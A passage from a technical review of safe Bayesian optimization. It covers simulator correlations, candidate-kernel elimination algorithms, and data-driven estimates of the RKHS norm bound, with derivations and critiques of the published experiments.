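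With one simulator, and a safety limit only on the real system, γ is unnecessary (own derivation). A simulator with a lower correlation is equivalent to one with a higher correlation whose output has been mixed with independent error, so it cannot be more informative about f₁. The standard deviation of f₁ is therefore largest at the lowest plausible correlation, and the user can compute it there with γ = 1. The prediction also changes with the correlation, so the band still needs an allowance for that difference. Computing the whole band for each correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 and taking the lowest lower bound gives −0.12 at x = 0.3. With several simulators, the correlations among them also matter, and this shortcut no longer applies.

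A follow-up by Lübsen and Eichler (2025), *An Analysis of Safety Guarantees in Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, covers unknown correlations under both the Bayesian and the frequentist interpretations, and again scales the band using an estimated confidence interval. In the frequentist case, an overestimated lengthscale can exclude the true function from the kernel's function space, but a wrong correlation strictly between −1 and 1 changes only the function's norm. For example, two functions of norm 1 that are orthogonal in the kernel's function space have a joint norm of 1.41 when r = 0 and 3.24 when r = 0.9 (own calculation, from the norm formula in the 2023 paper). A user who overestimates the correlation therefore needs a larger norm bound B but probably won't know that they do.

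### Tests on a simulated laser system

The 2023 paper tests the algorithm on a model of the laser synchronization system at European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany. The system is a chain of lasers, each with its own proportional-integral controller. The algorithm tuned the controller gains to reduce the root mean square of an error signal without letting it exceed 30. The whole experiment was simulated. The model with its nominal values stood in for the real system, and two copies with randomly altered disturbance filters served as supplementary simulators. At each step the algorithm evaluated the nominal model once and the supplementary simulators 15 times. It could run the supplementary simulators at unsafe settings, which helped it locate the boundary of the safe region.

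In the first test, with two lasers, Lübsen and colleagues varied the size of the alterations and averaged the results over 20 runs for each size. The algorithm needed more evaluations of the main system when the alterations were larger, but it found the optimum in every case.

The second test used five lasers, alterations of up to 10% and varying starting points. It compared the multi-task algorithm with a single-task algorithm similar to SafeOpt and with MoSaOpt, a line-search method that Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues (2023) had introduced in *A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System*. The multi-task algorithm found better settings than either, with fewer evaluations of the main system. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't tabulate the evaluation counts. Sampling the posterior doubled the computing time per step, which matters little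 when a real evaluation takes a lot of time or resources.

These runs did not use the theorem's multiplier. Lübsen and colleagues set β to 2 and τ to 0, so the half-width was 2γσ_Σ′. The theorem requires τ to be at least 1, because h(Σ″, Σ″) is 1. They justify the omission on the grounds that the theorem's bound covers all sources, while only the main system has to be safe. But the main system's prediction also depends on the correlation. After one simulator value of 1, the prediction is 0.50 for r = 0.5 and 0.89 for r = 0.9.

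This omission matters most when the correlation is poorly known. If the set of plausible correlations includes zero, the band is at least as wide as the single-task one. Simulator data can then enlarge the safe set only by raising the prediction, and the band does not account for errors in that increase.

The paper does not report how often the main system exceeded its limit, so the experiments provide little evidence about safety. They also do not compare the method with a multi-task GP that uses the best-fitting correlation. The gain over the single-task algorithm shows that good simulators reduce the number of evaluations needed on the real system, but it does not show how much γ reduces performance or whether it prevents violations.

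### How well a few measurements reveal the correlation

The benefit depends on ruling out low correlations early, which is hard with little data. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, generated a one-dimensional target function and two sources, each with a true correlation of 0.8 with the target. They fitted the standard multi-task GP to five measurements of the target and four of each source. In one representative run, the maximum-likelihood estimates of these correlations were +1.00 and −0.95. Over 25 runs, the estimates often had the wrong sign or an extreme value.

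They identify two causes. Users normally rescale each source by its own mean and standard deviation, and with a few measurements the errors in those numbers distort the correlation, even if one function is an exact linear image of the other. The second cause remains when the scaling is perfect. With N independent pairs of measurements at shared inputs, the standard error of the estimated correlation is at least

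(1 − r²) / √(N(1 + r²)).

For r = 0.8 and ten pairs this is 0.09, so an estimate of 0.8 is compatible with true correlations from about 0.62 to 0.98. Some of these are below the 0.72 required in the example.

Pairs of simulator and real measurements taken close together are not independent. Hvarfner and colleagues estimate that the effective number of pairs is at most the ratio of the sampled region's width to the lengthscale, raised to the power of the dimension. The initial safe set in the example spans 0.4, which is less than one lengthscale, so all real measurements there count as about one pair. If the hyperprior on the correlation is uniform between 0 and 1, and each source gives one measurement of 1 at the seed, the lower end of a set that excludes the lowest 5% of the probability rises only from 0.05 to 0.10 (own calculation).

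Hvarfner and colleagues recommend fitting each source's mean and scale as part of the model, allowing only non-negative correlations, and measuring both sources at some of the same inputs. Lübsen and colleagues already assume positive correlations. Shared inputs help estimate r, but in a safety task they must lie inside the current safe set, where the user needs the simulator least. Even in ordinary optimization, where a wrong correlation only wastes measurements, the standard multi-task GP did worse than a single-task GP on most test functions.

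### When simulator data repay the extra width

Using a single correlation for the whole domain also assumes that agreement near the seed carries over to untested settings. A flight simulator that omits motor limits may match the drone closely for gentle controllers but poorly for aggressive ones. Measurements of gentle controllers would then support a high r, and the GP would apply it to the aggressive ones too.

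This risk increases when the simulator lets the algorithm explore regions that real measurements have not reached, and access to such regions is one of the main attractions of transferred data. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) observes that a GP is confident about safety mainly near existing measurements, which keeps exploration local. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* takes its extra data from another agent, chosen by the Pearson correlation between the two agents' GP predictions. In one of its examples, the transferred data created three separate safe regions, and the algorithm explored all of them. Real measurements can correct the model once the algorithm is in a region, but the first evaluation there relies on the transferred data.

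Simulator data are worth the added width if earlier measurements on similar systems justify a high lower limit on the correlation, including at settings the algorithm has not tried. In the example, that limit is about 0.72 for one simulator run at the next grid point and about 0.57 for a noiseless simulator evaluated everywhere. If the user has only the seed and a vague hyperprior, the set of plausible correlations extends almost to zero, and a band that holds for all of them hardly benefits from the simulator. The simulator can still be used to choose which certified input to measure next, since a wrong choice wastes a measurement but does not endanger the system.

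## Keeping a list of candidate kernels and discarding those the data contradict

With a simulator, the band had to hold for every plausible correlation. A user can likewise require it to hold for every model in a list, whether the models differ in lengthscale, smoothness or type of kernel, and can drop those that the measurements contradict. Several optimization algorithms do this and have regret bounds. Safe exploration gains much less, because measurements rarely contradict the candidates that keep it from exploring further.

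### The worst-case envelope keeps its coverage

Each candidate p on the list gives a lower bound Lₚ(x) = μₚ(x) − βₚσₚ(x) and an upper bound Uₚ(x) = μₚ(x) + βₚσₚ(x). The worst-case envelope is the combined band from the first section:

L(x) = minₚ Lₚ(x),  U(x) = maxₚ Uₚ(x).

Suppose that the true kernel p* is on the list and that its own band contains f at all inputs with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever that band contains f,

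L(x) ≤ Lₚ*(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ Uₚ*(x) ≤ U(x)

at every input, so the envelope contains f with probability at least 1 − δ too.

Only the true kernel's band has to hold, so the proof does not divide δ among the candidates, as it would need to (using a union bound) if several bands all had to hold at once. The multipliers therefore do not depend on the length of the list, and a list of 1,000 kernels has the same guarantee as a list of two. Adding kernels to the list can only widen the envelope.

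In the Bayesian reading, this guarantee is stronger than the one from a hyperprior because it holds separately for each kernel on the list. In the earlier example, it would also hold for the 5% of drones with a short lengthscale. In the frequentist reading, a kernel counts as true if the norm of f under that kernel is below the bound B that the user assigned to it, and several candidates may qualify. If none does, the proof fails at its first step and the envelope has no guarantee.

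### A grid of hyperparameters or one closed-form bound

The envelope needs a separate GP for every candidate. Most of the computation is in factorizing each GP's kernel matrix, which takes a number of operations proportional to n³ for n measurements. A laptop can easily handle 20 candidate lengthscales with 100 measurements. But ten values for each of four lengthscales make 10,000 GPs, and two values for each of the 21 lengthscales in the Sarcos robot-arm data would make about two million. The closed-form bound of Capone and colleagues needs only two GPs once the user has found the box of plausible lengthscales.

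In return, the envelope is far narrower than the closed-form bound. In the example with one seed and lengthscales of 0.2 and 0.5, the lower limit at the seed is 0.79 with the envelope, compared with −2.47 with the closed-form bound. At x = 0.1, the envelope runs from −0.08 to 1.83, which is exactly the band for lengthscale 0.2, because that band contains the one for lengthscale 0.5.

A grid also leaves gaps, since the true lengthscale may lie between two grid values. For a fixed function, the nesting lemma covers this case, because the next shorter grid value is also correct if the user raises its norm bound. With ten values from 0.2 to 0.5, spaced by a constant ratio, the norm bound must rise by about 5% in one dimension and 23% in four (own calculation). The Bayesian reading has no such lemma, so the user can only check how much the bounds change between neighbouring grid values and add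 a margin.

### Discarding candidates by their prediction errors

The envelope would become narrower if the user could remove wrong candidates from the list. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Unknown Prior*, do this for optimization. Their candidates are GP priors, each with its own mean function and kernel, and the function is a random draw from one of them. It may also change over time. Their algorithm, PE-GP-UCB (for prior elimination), repeats four steps:

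1. Fit a GP to all the data under every remaining candidate.
2. Find the input and the candidate that together give the highest upper bound, and measure there.
3. Compute the prediction error η, the measured value minus what the chosen candidate had predicted.
4. Add η to the running total for that candidate, and drop the candidate if the total is too large.

A candidate that the algorithm has chosen N times by step t leaves the list when

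|Σ η| > √(ξₜ N) + Σ βσ,  with ξₜ = 2R² ln(mπ²t² / (3δ)).

Both sums run over the N steps at which the algorithm chose this candidate, R is the noise standard deviation, and m is the number of candidates at the start. For the true prior, each error consists of the measurement noise and the difference f − μ. The noise adds up to at most √(ξₜN), and the differences add up to at most Σβσ as long as the band holds. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never discards the true prior. This step requires a union bound over the candidates, which adds only 2R² ln m to ξₜ.

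With the same probability, the regret after T steps is at most of order

mM + √(m ξ_T T) + β_T √(m G_T T),

where M bounds the size of the function and G_T is the largest maximum information gain of any candidate. The first term covers the steps at which the algorithm drops a candidate, each of which may cost up to 2M. At every other step the regret is at most βσ − η plus noise, and the elimination test keeps the total of the errors η small. Compared with GP-UCB with a known prior, the main term is larger by a factor of √m, and it depends on the most complex candidate on the list instead of the true one.

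Ziomek and colleagues reason that if the data agree with only some of the candidates, the algorithm can reject the others, and if the data agree with all of them, it does not matter which one the algorithm uses. This holds for regret, which depends only on the inputs that the algorithm measures. But a safety test has to judge unmeasured inputs, where candidates that agree on all the data can disagree.

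The test can also keep an overconfident candidate that misses in both directions, because it adds errors with their signs, so errors of +1 and −1 cancel. This does not affect the regret bound, which depends only on the total. A safety application would need to compare each error with its own limit (own observation).

### Tests with unknown mean functions and office temperatures

The first experiment used 11 candidates with the same kernel and different mean functions. Ten of them had one tall hill, each in a different place, and the eleventh had only low hills. At every other step, the algorithms could not sample the true tall hill. Over 30 runs, PE-GP-UCB had the lowest regret and soon settled on the true prior. A method that picked the candidate with the highest marginal likelihood kept picking the same wrong one. Since the kernels were identical, this experiment shows that PE-GP-UCB can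 identify a mean function. That is easier than identifying a lengthscale, because a wrong mean produces large errors of constant sign.

In the second experiment, the algorithms had to find the warmest of over 50 temperature sensors in an office every ten minutes on 14 March 2004. One candidate kernel was estimated from each of the previous 13 days' readings. The likelihood method chose the kernel from 7 March, a Sunday like the test day, and did worse than PE-GP-UCB, which relied mostly on the kernels from 4 and 12 March.

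### A list of lengthscales that grows

PE-GP-UCB needs a complete list of candidate kernels at the start. In *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024) let the list grow, for a fixed function with one lengthscale shared by all dimensions. Their algorithm, LB-GP-UCB (for length-scale balancing), builds on Adaptive GP-UCB, which keeps shortening its only lengthscale and never returns to a longer one. LB-GP-UCB adds shorter lengthscales but keeps the longer ones.

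The candidate lengthscales are θ₀, θ₀e^(−1/d), θ₀e^(−2/d), …, where θ₀ is the initial guess and d is the number of dimensions. A candidate joins the list once the limit θ₀/g(t), which falls over time, has reached its value. Here g is the same kind of growth function as in Adaptive GP-UCB. The list then has about d ln g(t) members. (The published pseudocode reverses the inequality in the joining rule, which would contradict the candidate count in the paper's text.) When the lengthscale shrinks by a factor g, the norm bound grows by a factor g^(d/2), as the nesting lemma requires, whereas Adaptive GP-UCB uses g^d.

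At each step the algorithm picks the lengthscale with the smallest theoretical regret bound, given how often each has been used. It therefore uses long lengthscales more often, because their regret bounds grow more slowly. It discards a lengthscale if the average function value measured with it falls further below another's than its own uncertainty band allows. This works only if the function stays the same over time, since otherwise a low average may mean only that the lengthscale was used when the function's values were low.

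For a fixed growth function g, the regret bound is larger than that of GP-UCB with the best lengthscale by a factor of order d ln g(T). For Adaptive GP-UCB, the factor is g(T)^d. With g(t) = √t, d = 4 dimensions and T = 250 measurements, these expressions are about 11 and 62,500 (own calculation). This comparison omits a constant in the full theorem, (θ₀/θ*)^d · d ln(θ₀/θ*), where θ₀ is the initial guess and θ* is the best lengthscale. If θ* is a fifth of θ₀, the constant is about 4,000 in four dimensions. The advantage over Adaptive GP-UCB is therefore clearest in long runs or when the initial guess is close to the best lengthscale.

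Ziomek and colleagues tested LB-GP-UCB on the function with one hidden bump from the Adaptive GP-UCB paper, a standard five-dimensional test function, and two materials-design problems. Both algorithms escaped the local optimum in the first test, but Adaptive GP-UCB's total regret grew faster because it explored too much. On the materials problems, maximum likelihood and averaging over sampled lengthscales both got stuck. When the growth function was varied from t^0.25 to t^0.75, LB-GP-UCB chose similar lengthscales, while Adaptive GP-UCB's results changed considerably. LB-GP-UCB still requires a known noise level.

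### Random draws instead of upper bounds

In PE-GP-UCB, the candidate with the widest band tends to have the highest upper bound, so the algorithm spends most of its time on the most complex model. Sandberg and Chehreghani (2025), in *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, try to avoid this. Thompson sampling draws a random function from the posterior and measures where that function is highest. They study two versions:

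- PE-GP-TS draws one function from each remaining candidate, measures at the highest point of any of them, and eliminates candidates as PE-GP-UCB does. Its regret bound has an extra term for the uncertainty at the optimum, which they do not show to grow more slowly than T.
- HP-GP-TS eliminates nothing. It draws a candidate according to its posterior probability, then a function from that candidate. This requires a hyperprior over the list. The average regret per measurement tends to zero, but the guarantee is an average over the hyperprior. Their proof corrects an earlier one for the same algorithm.

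In three synthetic tests, each algorithm chose one of 500 inputs at each of 500 steps, and the researchers averaged the total regret over 500 runs. The candidates were six types of kernel in one test, eight lengthscales from 0.5 to 4 in another, and five guesses about which 4 of 16 input dimensions matter in the third.

| Algorithm | Kernel types | Lengthscales | Relevant dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
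| PE-GP-UCB | 121.6 | 114.2 | 389.0 |
| GP-UCB, true prior known | 68.5 | 48.3 | 217.3 |
| PE-GP-TS | 62.0 | 61.8 | 177.1 |
| HP-GP-TS | 39.2 | 31.4 | 88.3 |
| Thompson sampling with the most probable candidate | 84.3 | 30.2 | 87.2 |
| Thompson sampling, true prior known | 35.0 | 28.1 | 86.0 |

With elimination, not knowing the prior roughly doubles the regret, whether the algorithm uses upper bounds or random draws. With HP-GP-TS, not knowing the prior increases the regret by between 3% and 12%. Always using the most probable candidate worked equally well in two tests but badly in the first, where it sometimes settled too early on a wrong kernel.

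The elimination test removed few candidates. In the experiment with six kernel types, the two elimination algorithms removed at most one candidate on average in 500 steps. On three real data sets they removed fewer than one on average, and in some cases none in any of the 500 runs. PE-GP-UCB used the roughest kernel, a Matérn kernel, in more than 96% of its steps. It used the true kernel about 17% of the time, the same rate as choosing at random among the six. The posterior probabilities adapted much better and ended up as concentrated as if one candidate had 70% to 99% of the total.

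Sandberg and Chehreghani warn that a surviving candidate is not necessarily reasonable. The algorithm tests only the candidate it has just chosen, so a very pessimistic one may survive because it was never chosen.

### Testing the most pessimistic candidate as well

Margraf and colleagues test a pessimistic candidate. In their problem, the user controls a design, such as a reactor recipe, but not the environment, such as the impurities in the reactor's feed. They minimize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst environments, such as the worst 2%.

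Their algorithm, HE-CV-UCB, first picks the design and the candidate with the lowest lower bound on this risk. It then finds the candidate with the highest upper bound for the same design. It measures in the environment where these two bounds are furthest apart and applies the elimination test to both candidates. Finally, it recommends the measured design whose predicted risk is lowest under the worst surviving candidate. The regret bound has a factor of m where PE-GP-UCB has √m, because a step that eliminates one candidate can interrupt the error record of another. Margraf and colleagues do not know whether the larger factor is avoidable.

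In a small test, the environment's true lengthscale was 0.2 and the other two candidates were 2 and 8. The algorithm kept the true value in all five runs and dropped the other two after a median of 4 and 13 steps. The paper then compares the algorithm with four rivals on one synthetic problem and three applied ones: pushing an object with a robot, running a chemical reactor and configuring a software solver. In the 16 comparisons of the final design, the algorithm was significantly better in 4 and not significantly different in the other 12. These runs used a constant β = 3.

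The simulated reactor test comes closest to a safety problem, because the loss includes a large penalty for overheating and the cheapest recipes are the most likely to overheat. The candidates were nine models fitted to reactors of other sizes, so the true model may not have been on the list. HE-CV-UCB had the lowest final risk, but it limits risk only for the final recipe. During the search it may measure a recipe that overheats, which would be dangerous in a real plant.

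### Safety needs the opposite candidate

All five algorithms measure an input that looks promising under one of the candidates. If that candidate is wrong, the measured value is lower than the candidate predicted, and this shortfall is the evidence against it. The regret proof for PE-GP-UCB allows up to m such failures and counts 2M of regret for each. A safety task cannot tolerate these failures, and Adaptive GP-UCB has the same problem.

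A safe version would use the envelope instead (own construction). It would certify an input only if the lower bound is above the threshold for every surviving candidate. It would also apply the elimination test to all of them after every measurement, since one measurement is enough to compute an error for each candidate. The true kernel survives by the same argument as before, so the envelope over the survivors keeps its coverage once δ also allows for the noise term. If the list becomes empty, either the true kernel was never on it or an unlikely failure has occurred, and the algorithm should stop.

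Such an algorithm would be safe, but removing candidates would rarely enlarge its safe set. An elimination test detects errors that are too large for a candidate's band, so it removes overconfident candidates, such as the two smooth ones in the small CVaR test. The envelope's lower bound usually comes from the candidate with the widest band, and removing an overconfident candidate does not change that bound.

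The one-seed example shows how unequal the two cases are. Suppose someone could take the second measurement at x = 0.1 without risk, with β = 2 and δ = 0.05.

- If the true lengthscale is 0.2, the candidate with 0.5 leaves the list when the measured value differs from its prediction of 0.97 by more than 0.80. The probability of this is about 11%, or 0.4% with the β from the theorem for 30 steps on 21 grid points.
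- If the true lengthscale is 0.5, the candidate with 0.2 leaves the list only when the value differs from 0.87 by more than 1.31. The probability is less than one in a million.

(Both are own calculations.) A smooth function does not contradict a model that allows rough ones.

For a list of lengthscales, this tendency becomes a rule under the frequentist theory (own derivation). If the function's norm is below B for some lengthscale on the list, and the user raises the norm bound for the shorter ones as the nesting lemma requires, then the shortest candidate is also correct. The argument for why the true kernel survives elimination also applies to this candidate, so with high probability it is never discarded and the envelope always contains its band. The safe set is therefore never larger than the one from the shortest lengthscale alone, which needs only one GP.

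A list is more useful when the kernels are of different types and no candidate's function space contains all the others. HP-GP-TS easily identified periodic and linear kernels but often confused the squared-exponential, Matérn and similar kernels with one another. For a list to help a safe algorithm, the candidates must also make clearly different predictions at some input that all of them certify as safe.

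### The deadlock at the seed

The example fails this condition. The envelope rules out the step to x = 0.1 because the lower bound there is −0.08 for lengthscale 0.2, although it is 0.53 for lengthscale 0.5. The algorithm can therefore measure only at the seed, where, as with the hyperprior, measurements give no information about the lengthscale. The two candidates have identical errors and thresholds there, so no measurement can discard one and keep the other. Discarding the candidate with lengthscale 0.2 would require a measurement away from the seed, but that candidate rules out every such measurement on the grid.

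Only something other than more data from the seed can break the deadlock. The options below use the numbers of the example (own calculations):

- **A longer minimum lengthscale.** If knowledge of the system rules out lengthscales below 0.218, the envelope certifies x = 0.1.
- **A finer grid.** A step below 0.092 lets the algorithm advance under both candidates, at the price of more measurements.
- **More margin at the seed.** If the measured value there were 1.10 instead of 1, the lower bound at x = 0.1 would be just above zero. A user who can choose among several safe settings should therefore start from one far above the threshold, even if another looks more informative.
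- **A smaller multiplier.** Reducing β from 2 to 1.82 certifies x = 0.1, but lowers the coverage at a single input from 95.4% to 93.1%.
- **A second seed.** Suppose x = 0.2 is also known to be safe and gives a value of 1. The lower bound at x = 0.1 rises to 0.71 even for lengthscale 0.2. If x = 0.1 then also gives 1, the lower bound at x = 0.3 rises from −0.06 to 0.20, and the safe set grows past both seeds with both candidates still on the list.

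## Estimating the norm bound from data

A user who knows the right kernel and lengthscale still has to supply the norm bound B for a frequentist band. Two related algorithms try to estimate B from the measurements. Measurements give only a lower bound on the norm, so both algorithms also assume something about the function's complexity between the measured inputs.

### Engineering knowledge does not give a value for B

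Engineers often know how large a function can become or how steeply it can change, but neither fact gives a bound on its norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), like Fiedler and colleagues, finds no way to derive the norm bound B from such knowledge. The norm is well understood and formulas for it exist, but they require information about the function that nobody has.

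One is the Fourier formula from the nesting lemma, which gives even tiny, rapid ripples a large norm under the squared-exponential kernel. For example, a ripple with a height of 0.001 and a period of 0.5 that fades out over a distance of about 1 never has a slope above 0.013. Its norm under a kernel with lengthscale 0.5 is still about 69 (own calculation), compared with 1 for the much taller bump of width 0.5 in the first section. A valid B has to allow for such ripples, even though an engineer would never notice them.

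### Measurements give only a lower limit

When measurements are noiseless, the GP prediction with λ = 0 has the smallest norm, √(yᵀK⁻¹y), of all the functions that pass through them. The true function also passes through them, so its norm is at least this large. Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, show that this lower bound never decreases as data are added. For a test function built from 25 squared-exponential kernels, the bound nearly reached the true norm after about 40 random measurements, and measurements at the peaks and valleys alone gave over 90% of it. But a user who doesn't know the true norm can't tell how far below it the bound is. Scharnhorst and colleagues suggest multiplying the bound by a safety factor based on expert knowledge, and they note that this gives no hard guarantee.

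There is no upper limit because a bump can hide between the measurements. Write σ₀ for the posterior standard deviation with λ = 0, choose an unmeasured input z, and define

v(x) = k(x, z) − κ(x)ᵀK⁻¹κ(z).

The function v is zero at every measured input, equals σ₀²(z) at z, and has norm σ₀(z). Adding c·v to the smallest-norm function that fits the data leaves its values at the measured inputs unchanged but raises its squared norm by c²σ₀²(z). Since c can be any number, the data are compatible with every norm above the minimum.

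In the example with one seed, f(0) = 1 implies only that the norm is at least 1. With a lengthscale of 0.5, any function that equals 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 0.2 has a norm of at least 2.6 (own calculation). To certify x = 0.2, the user therefore has to know that the norm is below 2.6, and cannot learn this by measuring the seed again.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm, or an upper bound on it, from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as data accumulate. The method assumes noise-free measurements and safe access to the function. An engineer approximating a controller that a computer can evaluate anywhere has both, but a safe exploration algorithm has neither. Fiedler and colleagues raise a related objection to estimating a function's maximum slope, because the measurements needed for the estimate must already be safe.

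### PACSBO

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, propose an estimate that uses random functions to represent what might lie between the measurements. The name stands for "probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimization". At each step their program does the following:

1. A neural network proposes a value for B. Its inputs are the norm of the posterior mean and a measure of sampling density, both recorded at every step so far. Tokmak and colleagues train it on SafeOpt runs with artificial functions whose norms they know.
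2. The program draws q random functions that agree with the data up to noise. Each is a weighted sum of N copies of the kernel. One copy is centred at each measured input, with weights that make the sum fit the data. The others have random centres, and random weights between −a and a.
3. The program accepts B if it is at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin w.
4. Otherwise it draws more functions. Once their number reaches a maximum, it multiplies B by a safety factor and tests again.

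The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random numbers is likely to be from its expected value:

w = (largest possible norm − smallest possible norm) · √( ln(2/δ) / (2q) ).

With 5,000 functions and δ = 0.1, w is 1.7% of the range of possible norms. By the theorem, an accepted B is at least the true norm with probability at least 1 − δ if the true norm does not exceed the expected norm of the random functions.

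Hoeffding's inequality covers only the sampling error, which a computer could also reduce by drawing more functions. The guarantee therefore depends mainly on the assumption about the expected norm. For a unit-variance kernel, n measurements and an exact fit to the data, the mean squared norm of the random functions is (own derivation)

yᵀK⁻¹y + (N − n) · (a²/3) · (average of σ₀² over the domain).

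The first term is the square of the lower limit from the data. The second depends on N and a, which the user chooses. It shrinks as measurements fill the domain, but at the start it can be much larger than the first. In the one-seed example, with a domain from −1 to 1 and N = 100, a typical random function has a norm of 4.4 if a = 1 and 1.1 if a = 0.1. Measuring the seed again doesn't help the user choose between these two values of a.

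Tokmak and colleagues show how the estimate improves with more data. For a function of norm 1, the smallest acceptable B was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. They took these measurements at random points across the whole domain, which a safe exploration algorithm cannot do. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, measurements are few and a is too small.

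The experiments compared PACSBO with SafeOpt on a function of norm 2. With a = 1, PACSBO explored more of the domain than SafeOpt with B = 10. In a second test, both methods started from overly optimistic assumptions. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 sampled unsafe inputs, while PACSBO with a = 0.04 did not. But with N = 100 and a = 0.04, the second term of the formula is at most 0.05, so the random functions were hardly more complex than the data required. The neural network, which has no guarantee, must have kept this run safe.

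In a hardware test, the algorithm tuned two gains of a controller that balances a rotating pendulum, and none of its 15 samples caused a failure. Tokmak and colleagues proved a theorem about B but left for later work a proof that the whole algorithm is safe.

### Smaller norms on sub-domains

A function's norm on part of the domain is never larger than its norm on the whole domain, and it can be much smaller. This matters for safety because functions often change most abruptly in unsafe regions. For example, the state of a system that multiplies it by 0.9999 at every step decays to zero, but with a factor of 1.0001 it grows without limit. A performance measure may therefore drop sharply at the edge of stability, which gives it a large norm on the whole domain even if it varies slowly among the safe settings.

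PACSBO estimates B separately on the smallest convex region that contains all samples, on a 10% enlargement of it, and on the whole domain. It runs the SafeOpt step on each and measures the most uncertain of the three candidates. The bands can be narrower on the smaller regions because the data are denser and the function often behaves more simply there. The scheme needs at least two initial samples because a single sample does not span a region.

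*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead places several cubes of increasing size around every sample and also keeps the whole domain. This works with one seed. Each cube has its own grid, so the points can be much closer together than on one grid for the whole domain, which helps in high dimensions.

### A quantile instead of an average

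The 2025 algorithm also replaces Hoeffding's inequality. It draws m random functions that fit the data, sorts them by norm, discards the r largest and sets B to the largest remaining norm. If the neural network's proposal is higher, B is raised to it. The user chooses γ, the permitted probability that B is too small, and κ, the permitted probability that the random draw itself is misleading. The algorithm then discards as many functions as the following condition allows:

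Σᵢ₌₀ʳ C(m, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)^(m−i) ≤ κ,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i functions from m.

Tokmak and colleagues derive this from scenario optimization, a theory of decisions based on random samples. For a single number such as B, it amounts to estimating a quantile. With γ = 0.1, B has to exceed the norms of 90% of all functions that the generator could produce. If B is below that level, at most r of the m sampled norms are above it, and the sum is the probability of such a sample. The theorem also requires enough functions for discarding at least one:

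(1 − γ)^(m−1) · (1 + γ(m − 1)) ≤ κ.

For γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, this needs 64 functions. The experiments used 1,000 functions and the algorithm can discard about 78 of them, so B is roughly the 92nd percentile of the random norms (own calculation).

The assumption is now that, given the data, the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. Then, with confidence 1 − κ, the probability is at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ) that the band contains the function at all inputs and every measured input is safe. The experiments use γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, which gives 89%. A drone manufacturer would want a smaller γ, but reducing it to 0.01 requires about 660 random functions and moves B to at least the 99th percentile.

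The proof that this holds at all steps simultaneously has a gap. At each step, it takes the smaller of the new estimate and the previous one, so B never rises. But the smaller of two estimates is too low whenever either of them is, so the probability of failure can increase with every step (own derivation). The published pseudocode keeps the larger value instead. If the starting value is finite, that would make the claim true for all steps simultaneously, because a valid B would stay valid, but new data could never reduce B.

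The cubes add to the problem because the paper's corollary applies to one cube at a time, while the algorithm relies on all of them. A run with three cubes around each of 30 samples involves 91 domains, including the full domain, and each has its own 10% probability of failure.

The formula for β is also inconsistent with the paper's posterior formulas, because it sets the GP's noise variance λ to the noise standard deviation R, while they use R². With R = 0.01, the printed β after one measurement is B + 0.37, but matching the posterior formulas would require B + 4.29 (own calculation). If the code follows the printed formulas, the bands in the experiments were narrower than the theorem requires.

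### Simulations and hardware

To test the estimate of B, Tokmak and colleagues generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10. B was too low for two of them, or 1%, well below the permitted 10%. But the test favoured the method, because the test functions were random sums of kernels, like those used to set B. Also, after one sample, the random functions used to set B have a typical norm of about 12, which is higher than any of the 200 true norms (own calculation).

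The next test used a one-dimensional function of norm 5. With B = 25, SafeOpt stayed safe but did not find the optimum in the steps allowed. With B = 1, it sampled unsafe inputs. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. In a separate illustration with B at five times the true norm, SafeOpt could not certify any input.

The paper then compares the algorithms on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a walking robot. The researchers trained a controller for each task with a standard reinforcement-learning method. They then changed the simulation, for example by adding wind, and let each algorithm correct the controller.

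| Method | Safety violations | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| New algorithm | None | Higher reward in all six tasks |
| SafeOpt, small B | Frequent | No noticeable exploration in the two tasks with the most dimensions |
| SafeOpt, large B | Not the main problem | Mostly cautious or stopped early |

The paper attributes SafeOpt's lack of progress in the six- and eight-dimensional tasks to its coarse grid. The new algorithm's advantage there comes at least partly from its finer local grids, so these two tasks provide little evidence about the estimate of B.

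On the real pendulum, the algorithm again tuned two gains. It ran for 30 iterations without a violation and improved the controller considerably. The paper plots the explored area but gives neither its size nor a comparison with SafeOpt. If the iterations were independent, this result would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% per iteration (own calculation).

### When the true function is more complex than the random ones

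The theorem guarantees that B exceeds the norms of most random functions, but it guarantees nothing about the true function if that function does not resemble the random ones. This can happen with the paper's settings (own calculation).

An example uses its Matérn kernel with lengthscale 0.1, a safety threshold of 0, and a measurement of 1 at the centre of a cube of width 0.1. The program uses 50 copies of the kernel for a cube of this size. A typical random function then has norm 1.9, and the 92nd percentile is about 2.8. If the true function falls from 1 at the centre to −2 at the edge, as it might where a controller becomes unstable, its norm is at least 4.6. B is then too small unless the neural network outputs a higher value.

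The algorithm would then certify an input 0.02 from the centre, although the smallest-norm function with this drop is already −0.18 there. The estimate for the whole domain would have prevented this, because the random functions used for it have a typical norm of about 12. The program uses ten times as many kernel copies for the whole domain as for this cube, so part of the difference between the two estimates comes from its settings rather than the function.

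Tokmak and colleagues discuss this assumption openly. They write that it implies access to nature's own distribution of functions, which nobody has, and that generating random functions imposes a prior on f. In their words, "we essentially are in the Bayesian setting". They defend the approach on three grounds:

- SafeOpt also restricts the possible functions when it assumes a B in advance, and some restriction is unavoidable.
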